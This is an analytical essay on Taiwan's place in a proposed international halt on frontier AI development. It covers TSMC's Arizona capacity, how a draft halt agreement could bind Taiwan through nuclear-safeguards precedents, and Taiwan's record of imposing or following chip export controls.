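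TSMC planned 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona factory when it announced the project in 2020. In 2022 it gave a combined figure for the first two factories of 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month. For 2030 the example uses 100,000 a month because TSMC says it is building a "gigafab" cluster in Arizona, a term for sites that make at least that many, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. TSMC has published no capacity for its Arizona packaging plants, so the example's 20,000 packaging wafers a month for 2030 is an assumption.

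| If Taiwan's factories stopped at the end of | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona wafers a month | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Processors a year those wafers could supply | 6 million | 15 million | 30 million |
| Arizona packaging wafers a month | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Processors a year TSMC could package | 0 | 0 | 3.6 million |
| Finished processors a year | 0 | 0 | 3.6 million |

TSMC could package 22.5 million such processors a year at its current target of 125,000 packaging wafers a month. If Taiwan's packaging capacity doubled by 2030, the 3.6 million surviving processors would be about 7% of the total.

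The result hardly depends on the guess about wafers. Even if Apple and other customers kept half of Arizona's wafers in 2030, there would still be four times as many dies as TSMC could package. Packaging all 30 million processors would take about 167,000 packaging wafers a month, more than TSMC's current target for the whole company. So another wafer factory in Arizona would not increase emergency supply until someone built enough packaging capacity to match.

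If Intel, Amkor and other rival packaging companies could together package 10,000 wafers a month, they would add 1.8 million processors a year, though designers would first have to adapt their chips.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. TSMC brought hundreds of engineers from Taiwan to start the first Arizona factory, and its research staff, many of its suppliers and most of its experience are still in Taiwan. Some high-bandwidth memory also needs base dies from TSMC. Output in the first months would probably be well below the machines' capacity.

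A loss of 93% would be a disaster for the industry, but a halt agreement would still have to cover the remaining 3.6 million processors a year. Those would be equivalent to more than 7 million H100s, while even the largest frontier projects use only hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Whether the factories weaken Taiwan

The usual argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Taiwan can bargain with its chips only while buyers can't soon replace them.
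2. Factories abroad let buyers replace them.
3. The host government, not Taipei, controls what those factories make.
4. So each factory abroad reduces Taiwan's leverage.

The first premise follows from the definition of leverage. The second is only partly true so far, because wafers made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan if they have to go there for packaging. Taiwan's position will therefore change more when CoWoS packaging starts in Arizona, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, than when the second wafer factory opens in 2027.

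Taipei keeps some control over TSMC's foreign factories because TSMC is a Taiwanese company. The government can refuse to let it send more money abroad, and can restrict exports of the technology, parts and chemicals that those factories use. These powers would slow new factories much more than they would disrupt working ones, because Taipei has little influence over a plant's output once TSMC has installed the machines and trained local staff.

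The effect of TSMC's foreign factories on Taiwan's leverage depends on whom Taiwan is bargaining with. If North American customers buy three-quarters of TSMC's chips, in line with their share of its revenue, and Arizona has 15% of TSMC's capacity in 2030, Arizona could meet a fifth of those customers' needs, provided it had enough packaging capacity. Losing the other four-fifths would still be ruinous for them. American military needs are much smaller, and Arizona could probably cover those.

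A country that buys 1% of the world's AI chips could replace everything Taiwan withheld if TSMC's Arizona factories diverted a fifteenth of their output to it. Unless the United States joined in the refusal, Taiwan would lose its power to cut off small buyers long before it lost its power to hurt the United States.

A good reply to the worry that Taiwan will lose its technical lead is that the most valuable parts of the industry are staying there. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan, next to its researchers, and is building more than twice as many plants at home as abroad. A government that took control of the Arizona factories could keep making existing chips for some time but would struggle to develop the next generation without Taiwan.

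The reply is weaker for a halt, which depends on how many capable chips exist, because slightly older chips are capable enough. A buyer two generations behind might need about twice the electricity for the same work. Even an N-2 rule that worked perfectly would only make a state using Arizona's chips use that extra electricity, and would not keep it below a cap on training.

Supporters of the investment also argue that it wins American goodwill. It helped secure tariff relief under the January 2026 trade deal, and it may have helped Taiwan reject the demand to move 40% of its chip supply chain. There is much less evidence that it has secured American protection. TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment to $165 billion in March 2025, but in May 2026 Trump was still calling an arms package for Taiwan a bargaining chip with China.

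While the money is still unspent, Taipei can delay its approval, which gives American officials a reason to keep Taipei cooperative. TSMC can't move a finished factory back to Taiwan, so the United States gains leverage with each plant that opens, and Taiwan can bargain only over the plants still to come. Taipei would do well to approve wafer factories more readily than packaging plants, since packaging would let Arizona operate without the island, but its July approval covered both.

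Building factories abroad can still serve TSMC's own interests. Wei attributes the company's overseas decisions to customers' wishes for "some geographic flexibility" and to support from host governments. TSMC would also rather keep some production through a war than none. But Taiwan's government bargains for the whole island, so it has to care whether foreign customers could manage without Taiwan.

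### What this means for halt-conditioned supply

American export rules already bind TSMC in Taiwan, but only through the threat of penalties. American officials could enter TSMC's Arizona factory, examine its records and seize chips with the help of American courts. Officials enforcing a halt agreement would need Taipei's permission to do the same in Hsinchu.

If the United States joined a halt, production in Arizona would make enforcement somewhat less dependent on Taiwan. American inspectors could count every wafer there without Taipei's consent. But 80% to 90% of TSMC's advanced capacity and nearly all of its packaging would still be in Taiwan in 2030, so the agreement would have a large gap if Taiwan stayed out.

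The factories matter more if the United States refuses to join the agreement. Until TSMC can package chips in Arizona, Taiwan could stop the company's supply of finished AI chips to America almost completely, though it is very unlikely to try because Washington has so much power over Taiwan's defence. By 2030, on the assumptions above, the United States could make 3.6 million processors a year without Taiwan and sell some of them to other states outside the agreement. Taiwan could still slow American companies severely by refusing to supply them, but it could no longer keep American AI development to a low level.

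Building abroad also adds governments that would have to enforce the halt. In 2026 TSMC makes advanced AI chips only in Taiwan and the United States, and Japan joins them in 2028. Samsung's factories add South Korea, and Intel's packaging plant adds Malaysia. Each government would have to license exports, admit inspectors and prosecute smugglers for as long as the halt lasted. If each had a 95% chance of doing this for ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be 90% for two governments and 77% for five.

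A halt might slow the move abroad. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, a cost it can afford while demand exceeds supply. If an agreement cut demand for AI chips, the company would have a commercial reason to postpone its unbuilt plants in Arizona and keep its cheaper ones in Taiwan full. American tariffs would give it a reason to keep building in Arizona, since relief from chip duties depends on building in the United States.

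The United States and Japan could sign a treaty covering TSMC's factories in Arizona and Kumamoto, but most of the production would still be in Taiwan, whose government usually can't sign treaties in its own name.

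## How Taiwan could be bound by an agreement it may be unable to sign

The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest public proposal for supervising Taiwan's chip factories. They suggest that Taiwan accept the rules without signing, as they believe it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear comparison is a good guide to how inspections could work but a poor guide to who would make the decisions.

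### What the draft would require of chipmakers

Two institutions would run the agreement. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep records.

Under Article VI, inspectors would monitor new AI chips from fabrication onward, following the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chip is in a declared data centre. A factory where tracking is impossible, or hasn't begun, would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its tracking arrangements. So if Taiwan did not let inspectors in, the draft would require TSMC to stop making AI chips, whoever the customer was.

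The rules for sales depend on the goods and the buyer. A presumption means officials start from a given answer and need a reason to depart from it.

| Goods | Sold to a party | Sold to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approval, with tracking | Presumed denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Presumed denial |
| Other chips made at 28 nm or below, and equipment for them | Unrestricted | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

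Equipment gets stricter treatment because it lasts longer. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave.

The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. If each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips lasts five years, replacing them takes about 4 million new chips a year. TSMC's packaging target is enough for about 22.5 million a year, so a cap at replacement level would leave more than four-fifths of that capacity without AI work.

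Article VIII adds limits on research, including research into better ways of making AI chips. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, would probably fall under these limits. The technical body could allow such work under supervision or prohibit it.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this kind of tracking is technically sufficient today because so few companies make the essential parts. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the hardest ones for Taiwan.

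### How Taiwan came under nuclear inspection

Scher and colleagues concede in their notes on Article III that Taiwan "complicates" the design of the halt agreement. They would encourage Taiwan to adhere "much as it adheres to the NPT without having signed it", referring to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the halt agreement's principles, make formal arrangements and open its sites to inspectors.

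The Republic of China ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, according to a State Department assessment that the White House sent to Congress in January 2014. Beijing later called the ratification "illegal", but Taiwan has kept to the treaty, and the United States regards it as bound by the treaty. Taiwan made that commitment when it was a widely recognised state, and it has made no similar commitment about AI.

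The inspections are based on a separate agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. They signed it on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the terms. The agency keeps an inventory of nuclear equipment and material that the United States has supplied to Taiwan, and of the nuclear material Taiwan makes with them. Taiwan may not use anything on the list for a military purpose, and inspectors check that it complies. Arbitrators settle disputes. Any of the three parties can leave on six months' notice, and otherwise the agreement lasts as long as the nuclear cooperation agreement between Taiwan and the United States.

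Despite that link, the inspections continued after Washington withdrew recognition from Taiwan in 1979, because the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing agreements in force. The act also let Washington make new agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan, its unofficial embassy. In December 2013 the institute and its Taiwanese counterpart signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement. One clause makes the new agreement the legal successor to the old one, so the inspections agreed in 1971 could continue without a new treaty between Taiwan and the IAEA.

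The 1971 agreement covered only American supplies, and other countries could not sell to Taiwan directly because they had to require inspections too. Washington solved this by having Australia, Canada, France and several other suppliers agree that their exports would legally count as American, which brought those exports under the same inspections. In practice the IAEA came to inspect everything nuclear on the island, although the State Department could find no clear legal duty on Taiwan to allow this, apart from Taiwan's own view of the NPT. The 2013 agreement created a clear legal duty for Taiwan to allow these inspections.

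The most useful precedent for AI is probably Taiwan's acceptance of the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger IAEA inspection measures, through an exchange of two letters in 1998. An IAEA official proposed it in March, and Taiwan's regulator agreed in June. Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to come under those measures, and the regulator, now called the Nuclear Safety Commission, points out that most IAEA members took much longer. Taiwan took on this new obligation 27 years after losing its UN seat. China had by then been an IAEA member for 14 years and did not prevent the arrangement.

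### The secret weapons work

Taiwan kept working toward a nuclear bomb after it ratified the NPT. In 1967 its defence ministry had planned to acquire the means to produce plutonium for weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits the physicist Wu Ta-you, a presidential adviser, with helping to stop that plan, but related work continued.

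The United States pressed Taiwan hard in the mid-1970s, and the cabinet publicly declared that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. By April 1977 Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, the Taipei Times reported from declassified documents. The next year an American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, Washington protested again and Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave a firmer pledge.

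*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) calls the American campaign of the 1970s successful and mostly secret. But in the late 1980s Taiwan again moved to set up a secret plant for separating plutonium. The United States intervened, and in 1988 Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

By then Taiwan had ratified a treaty, signed an inspection agreement and made two explicit pledges. Washington could hold Taiwan to these commitments, but enforcing them depended heavily on American intelligence and pressure. Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel as well as for its defence, so it had a lot to lose by breaking them. A declaration about AI chips would achieve little without similar inspections and consequences.

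Taiwan's later record is much better. It became a democracy, which makes a large secret programme harder to run, and the IAEA has repeatedly found no sign that nuclear material there has been diverted from peaceful use. In 2014 the State Department described the recent years of Taiwan's nuclear programme as "without blemish".

### Beijing's veto

In 1971 China belonged to neither the IAEA nor the NPT. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, when inspections in Taiwan were already well established. Even now it is only one of many members of the IAEA's board. Under the draft halt agreement, by contrast, China would have a veto from the first day over rules for Taiwan's most important industry.

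The council could amend the whole agreement without the consent of other parties, who could only make recommendations. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently unusable. The draft counts everything from 28 nanometres down as advanced, so Taiwan would lose nearly all of TSMC's modern factories if it withdrew. By comparison, the nuclear agreement of 2013 allows either side to leave on a year's notice, though key controls still apply to anything already supplied.

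The American veto gives Taiwan some protection, because China could not impose a new restriction on TSMC without American agreement. The veto helps much less when Taiwan needs the council to act. If Taiwan wanted a production cap raised, or if TSMC needed a new machine, China could withhold its agreement.

Article XII is a more serious danger. It lets a party take "Protective Actions", including military ones, against any state or "other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence. Force is meant to be a last resort, and the article prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. Ordinary chip production would not justify an attack, because it does not aim at superintelligence. But the attacking party judges first whether an activity has that aim, and the council reviews the judgment later. On a literal reading, China could veto a finding against itself. The article would therefore give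 China a legal pretext for attacking a chip factory or data centre in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues could reduce this risk by requiring the council's approval before any action against a place that has accepted inspections.

They do expect the council to grow, and suggest that other states with "specific leverage over AI development" could join. Taiwan has more of that leverage than almost anywhere else, but China does not accept that it is a state and would have to agree to any new member, so a seat for Taiwan is unlikely. A guaranteed say on decisions about its own factories might be easier to negotiate.

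### Inspectors and trade secrets

TSMC's most valuable secrets are its process recipes, such as the temperatures, gases and timings of thousands of steps. An inspector who only counts chips doesn't need to see them. For 13 years under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could watch the gates of a missile plant and check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to police this way, because a die fits in a pocket and inspectors can tell little about what it can do by looking at it. They would have to count wafers and dies inside the plant as well.

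Merely counting chips would reveal the manufacturer's yield, which is a commercial secret. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 50 of them work. Inspectors would have to account for the ten rejects too, since the draft treats defective chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction, so they would learn that the yield was 83%. Competitors would want that figure because it shows what each chip costs to make and how mature the process is.

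Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The secrecy rule therefore protects TSMC from leaks to the public or to third countries, but not from the two governments with the most interest in helping its competitors. China backs SMIC, and the United States has owned a stake in Intel since 2025. SMIC couldn't learn how to make a 3-nanometre chip from a yield figure, but TSMC also holds its customers' designs, and those customers would want to know who could see them.

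The draft does not settle whether Chinese nationals would inspect chip factories, because it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. It does require American and Chinese inspectors to approve, in person, any AI training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would bring Chinese officials into some Taiwanese data centres. A party inspected for a suspected violation has the right to approve the inspection team, but Taiwan might not have that right if it were not formally a party.

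The 2013 nuclear agreement has a better rule. If the IAEA ever stopped inspecting, the United States could send its own staff, but Taiwan could refuse them on reasonable grounds and could send escorts with those it accepted. A chip agreement could copy this rule and state that refusing Chinese nationals is reasonable. Beijing would then want another way to check the results. It might accept inspectors from third countries, along with sealed containers and tamper-proof cameras. The IAEA already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

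### Whether Taiwan could still buy equipment

On a literal reading, the draft could cut TSMC off from the machines it needs. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this problem. It is an inference from how their clauses fit together:

1. Parties must presume denial when selling chipmaking equipment to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State".
2. If Taiwan accepts the rules without becoming a party, TSMC's factories there are outside any party state.
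3. ASML and the American toolmakers would probably be in party states, so they would have to refuse TSMC.

The same clause would stop NVIDIA's Arizona-made dies from going to Taiwan for packaging, since an unpackaged die is still an AI chip. Article I also lets only parties to the agreement own or operate factories that make AI chips, so even TSMC's existing plants would violate it.

This is almost certainly a drafting gap, because Scher and colleagues want chip production to continue under supervision, and most of it happens in Taiwan. But both obvious fixes have problems. Beijing might propose that Taiwan is already covered as part of China. TSMC could then buy equipment, but the agreement would make Beijing responsible for controlling factories in Taiwan, which Taipei could never accept. If Taiwan were instead treated as a party in its own right, the whole council would have to approve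 each equipment sale, and China could veto any of them. If China vetoed them all, TSMC's factories would keep running for a while, but it could not replace worn-out machines or expand.

In the 2013 nuclear agreement, the United States gave Taiwan standing permission to send used fuel to France for reprocessing, so Taiwan did not have to ask each time. The council could likewise give standing approval to spare parts and replacement machines for TSMC's existing factories before the chip agreement took effect. Either side can suspend the nuclear permission. For chips, it would be safer to require both council members to agree before withdrawing approval, so that China could not withdraw it alone. The council would then decide case by case only on equipment for new capacity.

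### Ways to bind Taiwan without a signature

Scher and colleagues mention declarations and formal arrangements but do not choose between them. Taiwan could also act through its own law, or the United States could control TSMC's sales without any promise from Taipei.

| Form | What binds Taiwan or TSMC | Access for inspectors | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A public promise | By invitation | Taiwan's government |
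| Contract with the technical body | Written terms, with arbitration | As the contract sets out | Either side, after notice |
| Taiwanese law | A statute that courts enforce | If the statute grants it | Taiwan's legislature |
| US law alone | American export rules | None without Taipei's consent | The US government |

A declaration is the easiest option and the least offensive to Beijing, since it does not require anyone to recognise Taiwan. The nuclear history suggests it would also be the weakest. It could serve as a first step while officials negotiate a firmer commitment.

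Taiwan has used domestic law as a substitute for treaty membership before. In March 2009 the legislature approved two UN human rights covenants and passed an act giving them domestic legal force. The UN later refused Taiwan's ratification documents, but the act took effect anyway. The Foreign Trade Act already allows the government to refuse chip exports to countries outside the agreement, but it would also need powers to admit foreign inspectors and limit production to enforce a halt. A statute would bind TSMC more directly than a government promise, though a later legislative majority could repeal it.

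American law would be the quickest option, since TSMC has stopped affected orders almost at once when American rules changed. It could stop TSMC from selling to non-parties. But it would not put inspectors inside a factory in Hsinchu, and China would be unlikely to accept the American government's count of how many chips TSMC had made. It would also leave the arrangement dependent on American policy.

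A contract with the technical body comes closest to the nuclear arrangement and is probably the best basis for a halt. The unofficial American and Taiwanese offices could sign the main text, and the technical body could accept its part by letter, as the IAEA did in 1998. The contract could also include the protections missing from the draft, such as standing approval for equipment, a right to refuse inspectors and a way for Taiwan to withdraw without losing its factories.

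Its main weakness is that the technical body answers to the council, so China could block the contract or later stop the inspections. Under the 2013 nuclear agreement, if the IAEA stops its inspections for any reason, Taiwan and the United States must immediately arrange equivalent ones, between themselves if necessary. A similar clause would keep TSMC's production under some supervision, though China would have less reason to trust the results.

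Giving Taiwan a vote also has a precedent. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific, which includes China, has a category called "fishing entity" that lets Taiwan accept its rules in writing and take part in decisions as "Chinese Taipei". The category exists largely because Taiwan has one of the biggest fishing fleets in the region, and the rules would fail if Taiwan were exempt. A halt agreement could create a similar category for a "chip-producing entity". Beijing might resist, since chips matter far more to it than tuna, but it would have the same practical reason to agree, because a halt would also fail without Taiwan.

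The strongest arrangement would be an inspection contract enforced by a Taiwanese statute, with American export rules as a backup. Taiwan would do best to settle the terms before it admits the first inspector, because until then the council cannot monitor most of the world's AI chip production without Taiwan's consent.

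## Whether Taiwan would refuse chips to states outside a halt

No government appears to have asked Taiwan whether it would refuse chips to countries outside a halt, so its past conduct is the best guide. Taiwan has joined other governments' embargoes several times. It has tried only once to restrict chips to a country on its own initiative, and it backed down after two days.

### Russia since 2022

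Taiwan began tightening exports to Russia on 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In April it put 57 categories of high-tech goods under control, including memory chips and telecommunications equipment. It had first consulted like-minded governments (Taiwan Today, *Taiwan expands economic sanctions against Russia over Ukraine invasion*, 2022). It added another 52 products in January 2023. The economy ministry said these additions were in line with American and European restrictions and that it would strictly limit licences (Taiwan Today, 2023). In February 2024 Taiwan added 77 machine tool items (Thomson Reuters, *Taiwan export control scope expansion of machine tools to Russia and Belarus*, 2024).

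Taiwanese companies went along with the export controls on Russia. Trade officials met with them behind closed doors for a month before publishing the April list, and a spokesman said most supported it, according to the Taipei Times' *Russian export controls tightened*. An American official had said the week before that TSMC had already left the Russian market. But the companies had little to lose. Taiwan had so little direct trade with Russia that the Taipei Times (2023) called its part in the sanctions largely symbolic.

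The Russian case is good evidence that Taiwan will join an embargo quickly and maintain it for years when its partners lead and the cost is low. It doesn't show whether Taiwan would do the same to a customer it needs. Taiwan also took two years to extend its controls to all the goods it wanted to cover, which would be far too slow for a halt, although AI chips are a much narrower category than "high-tech goods".

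### South Africa in September 2025

South Africa ended official ties with Taiwan nearly three decades ago, but Taiwan kept an unofficial embassy in Pretoria, the capital. From 2023 South Africa pressed Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry announced that 47 products would need its approval before export to South Africa. These were the first chip controls Taiwan had imposed on a country unilaterally, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025).

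The permit requirement was meant to work as a ban. The ministry said it would issue no licences until the harm to Taiwan had ended, and an unnamed official called the measure a strong warning, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news. The restricted goods included memory and solar cells as well as processors. Exports could continue during a 60-day notice period, so none would have stopped before late November.

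Two days later the ministry suspended the plan. The foreign ministry explained that South Africa had asked for negotiations. That could count as a success, since the threat produced an offer of talks before it did Taiwan any harm. BusinessTech took the suspension as a sign that Taiwan was uncomfortable using chips as a weapon, possibly because of the effect on companies such as TSMC. I lean toward BusinessTech's reading, because a government confident in its threat could have let the notice period run while it talked.

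Taiwan had exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa the year before, but China's foreign ministry still accused Taipei of deliberately destabilising global supply chains.

Lin Chia-lung, Taiwan's foreign minister, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors, the Taipei Times reported. But in November he said that Taiwan would have to respond if others harmed its interests and was assessing chip controls as one option, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Some commentators wanted him to go further. Vaswani (2025), in *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often*, called the South African measure necessary and argued that Taiwan has only a short time to turn its technical lead into diplomatic influence.

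### Who moved first and what it cost

| Restriction | Who acted first | Taiwan's delay | Cost to Taiwan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Western governments, 2022 | Days for the first controls, six weeks for the main list | Minimal trade | Controls widened repeatedly |
| Huawei and SMIC | United States, 2019 and 2020 | Between four and six years | Small, since American rules already applied | In force |
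| AI chips to all of China | United States, 2022 | More than four years so far | Larger, with a reaction from Beijing expected | Under review |
| South Africa | Taiwan | None | About $4 million of goods a year | Suspended after two days |

Taiwan follows its partners' export controls more readily than it starts its own. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) described Taiwan's export-control listing of Huawei and SMIC as a deliberate move toward the United States in security as well as regulation. Discussing the planned AI chip controls, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that some of Taiwan's measures would correspond to American ones because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) with the United States, according to Tom's Hardware.

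But a partner's lead isn't enough. Taiwan took days to follow Washington on Russia but years on AI chips, probably because controls on AI chips would affect an industry it depends on and would anger Beijing. Four decisions are a small sample, and only the one on South Africa was Taiwan's own idea, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, two useful questions about any halt are whether the United States is asking and how much Taiwan would lose.

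### What refusal would cost

Chips made up about a third of Taiwan's exports in 2025, and servers and other computing equipment made up somewhat more. How much of this trade a halt would put at risk depends on which customers Taiwan has to refuse and whether the agreement also limits production.

TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that customers in North America provided 74% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025. China provided 9%, the rest of Asia-Pacific excluding Japan another 9%, and everyone else the remaining 8%. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by where the customer is headquartered, so an NVIDIA chip that ends up in a data centre in Brazil or the Gulf counts as a North American sale. The figures therefore show whose orders TSMC depends on, but overstate how many of its chips stay in North America.

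Refusing small customers has cost TSMC very little so far. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, says the company avoided financial damage from American controls because demand far exceeded supply. TSMC raised its prices and made record profits while turning Chinese companies away.

A cap on production would end those conditions. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion, and high-performance computing accounted for 68% of it, as reported by Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That category is wider than AI. Let *a* be the part of it that comes from AI processors. At replacement level, the draft agreement's cap would allow about 4 million processors a year, against a TSMC packaging target of about 22.5 million. If revenue fell in proportion, then

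share of revenue lost = 0.68 × *a* × (1 − 4/22.5).

| AI's part of high-performance computing | Share of TSMC's revenue lost | Loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 28% | $13 billion |
| Three-quarters | 42% | $20 billion |
| All | 56% | $26 billion |

These figures are rough because the draft allows some growth above replacement, TSMC may not yet be packaging as much as its target, and chips would probably become more expensive if governments limited their number. Other products could use some of the idle factories, but nowhere near all of them. Smartphone chips brought in 21% of revenue, so TSMC would have to more than double that business to make up even the smallest loss in the table.

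If the whole semiconductor industry shrank by 28% to 42%, Taiwan's economy would shrink by 6% to 8%, because chips are about a fifth of it. That doesn't count losses at the companies that build servers. In 2009, its worst year in recent decades, Taiwan's economy shrank by less than 2%.

The cap would also make cheating more profitable. In 2026 a permitted buyer would have taken any wafer that goes to a forbidden one, so the seller gains only the extra amount the forbidden buyer pays. Under a halt, Taiwan would most need customers because most of its AI capacity would be idle, and the same wafer would be an additional sale. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, so each extra $100 of sales would add at least $66 in gross profit.

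### The parties, TSMC and the public

President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party presents export controls as self-protection. Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim said in July 2025 that the aim was to stop Taiwanese technology from being used against Taiwan's own security. She admitted that this had been "a very challenging conversation" with private businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Aims to Ensure Its Security With Tech Export Controls* (2025). The self-protection argument works well for controls on China but is weaker for a halt, which might require Taiwan to refuse chips to countries that have never threatened it.

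The Kuomintang, the larger party in the opposition majority, favours dialogue and trade with China, and it has criticised TSMC's move to America more than sales to the mainland. In March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC to the United States. I expect the Kuomintang would object to a refusal aimed at China alone and find it much easier to accept a halt that Beijing had joined. This is a guess based on the party's general outlook, since neither the Kuomintang nor the smaller Taiwan People's Party seems to have taken a position on a halt.

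TSMC's conduct is easier to predict. The company would rather sell to everyone, but it obeys rules that would be too damaging to break. It would probably fight a production cap harder than a ban on sales to particular countries.

There seems to be no polling on whether Taiwanese voters would accept lost sales for the sake of a halt. BusinessTech wrote in 2025 that Lai's tough line on China had not always been popular and that many people wanted the government to focus on their livelihoods. TSMC makes up more than a third of the value of Taiwan's main stock index, so a cap would reduce many voters' savings. A halt that lasted decades would have to survive several changes of government, and the next presidential election is due in January 2028.

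The table compares four possible halts. The likelihoods are judgements based on this record.

| Halt | Who would be refused | Pressure on Taipei | Would Taiwan enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China lead | The few countries that stay out | Both powers push for refusal | Very likely |
| United States leads, China stays out | China and any country that sides with it | Washington for, Beijing against | Likely, but with smuggling |
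| United States refuses to join | American companies | Washington against, the parties for | Very unlikely |
| United States joins and later leaves | At first outsiders, then American companies | Washington changes sides | Only until Washington leaves |

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement. They expect a coalition of the two powers to attract nearly all other states, so Taiwan would be refusing only a few minor customers. Those refusals would still matter, because if Washington and Beijing stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would overtake the two powers, likely within a couple of years.

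Nearly everything in Taiwan's record suggests it would refuse chips to states outside a halt. The United States would be asking, American law would already bind TSMC, and for once Beijing would want Taiwan's export controls to work. The opposition would have little reason to object. Taiwan would lose the AI business that the cap removed whether or not it enforced the ban on sales to non-parties. In return for enforcing it, Taiwan could hope for some influence over the rules and less suspicion from Beijing about what its factories were making.

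Refusing chips to states outside a halt would be awkward for Beijing and might be for Taipei. Beijing accused Taipei of destabilising supply chains over $4 million of goods for South Africa, and under a halt it would need Taipei to cut off whole countries, some of them friendly to China. It would probably prefer American licensing rules to block the sales, so that it never had to endorse a Taiwanese embargo. If Paraguay, one of the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan, stayed out, Taiwan would have to refuse chips to a formal ally. The quantities would be trivial for TSMC, but even a hundred processors would be a serious concern under a halt.

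Enforcement would be strongest at the factory, where TSMC would know how many chips it had made and inspectors could check the count. Server makers, distributors and freight companies later in the supply chain are harder to monitor. NVIDIA said on 4 December 2026 that it was re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan for compliance with American rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This suggests that, after four years of American controls, the company still can't reliably track where its products go.

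### A halt led by the United States with China outside

Most of this policy already exists in American law and in the controls Taiwan is preparing. A halt would extend the restrictions to more goods and allow no licences. The United States would press Taiwan to comply and could reward it with weapons and tariff relief.

China would press in the other direction. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought a little over a quarter of Taiwan's exports in 2025, and Beijing has withdrawn tariff preferences from Taiwanese goods before, most recently in 2024. TSMC's direct loss would be smaller. At 9% of its revenue, Chinese customers would have been worth about $4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the American rule of November ended some of that business. Officials in Taipei would worry more about military pressure than about these economic losses.

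Taiwan would probably still comply, as it did with the restrictions on Huawei. But this halt would require more of Taiwan than the existing controls do and might achieve less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. A perfect Taiwanese embargo would lengthen that time by an uncertain amount, because China would still have Huawei's chips and the ones already in the country. Taiwanese legislators could fairly ask why Taiwan should risk Chinese retaliation for so little time.

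The cap would also cause trouble, because if American companies stopped building larger models, their orders would fall and TSMC would no longer be short of capacity. TSMC would then have more reason to want the Chinese orders it could easily turn away in 2026. I expect Taiwan would pass the rules and TSMC would obey them, but there would be more cases like the one in Keelung.

### A halt that the United States refuses to join

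If China, or a group of European and Asian governments, agreed to a halt and the United States stayed out, a policy of supplying only participating states would require Taiwan to deny chips to the United States, its protector and largest customer.

North American customers would have paid TSMC about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 if their share of its revenue had not changed, or $138 billion over a year at that rate. Not all of that comes from AI chips, but if a third did, Taiwan would have to refuse sales worth more than 10,000 times the trade at stake in South Africa, where it changed its mind in two days. The draft's limits on other modern chips would also put Apple's phone processors under the control of an institution the United States had rejected.

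Washington could respond by delaying weapons deliveries and raising tariffs, or by cutting off spare parts for TSMC's factories, which would eventually stop production for all customers. People who want a halt whatever the consequences might welcome that, since it would end the supply of new AI chips, but Taiwan's economy would collapse.

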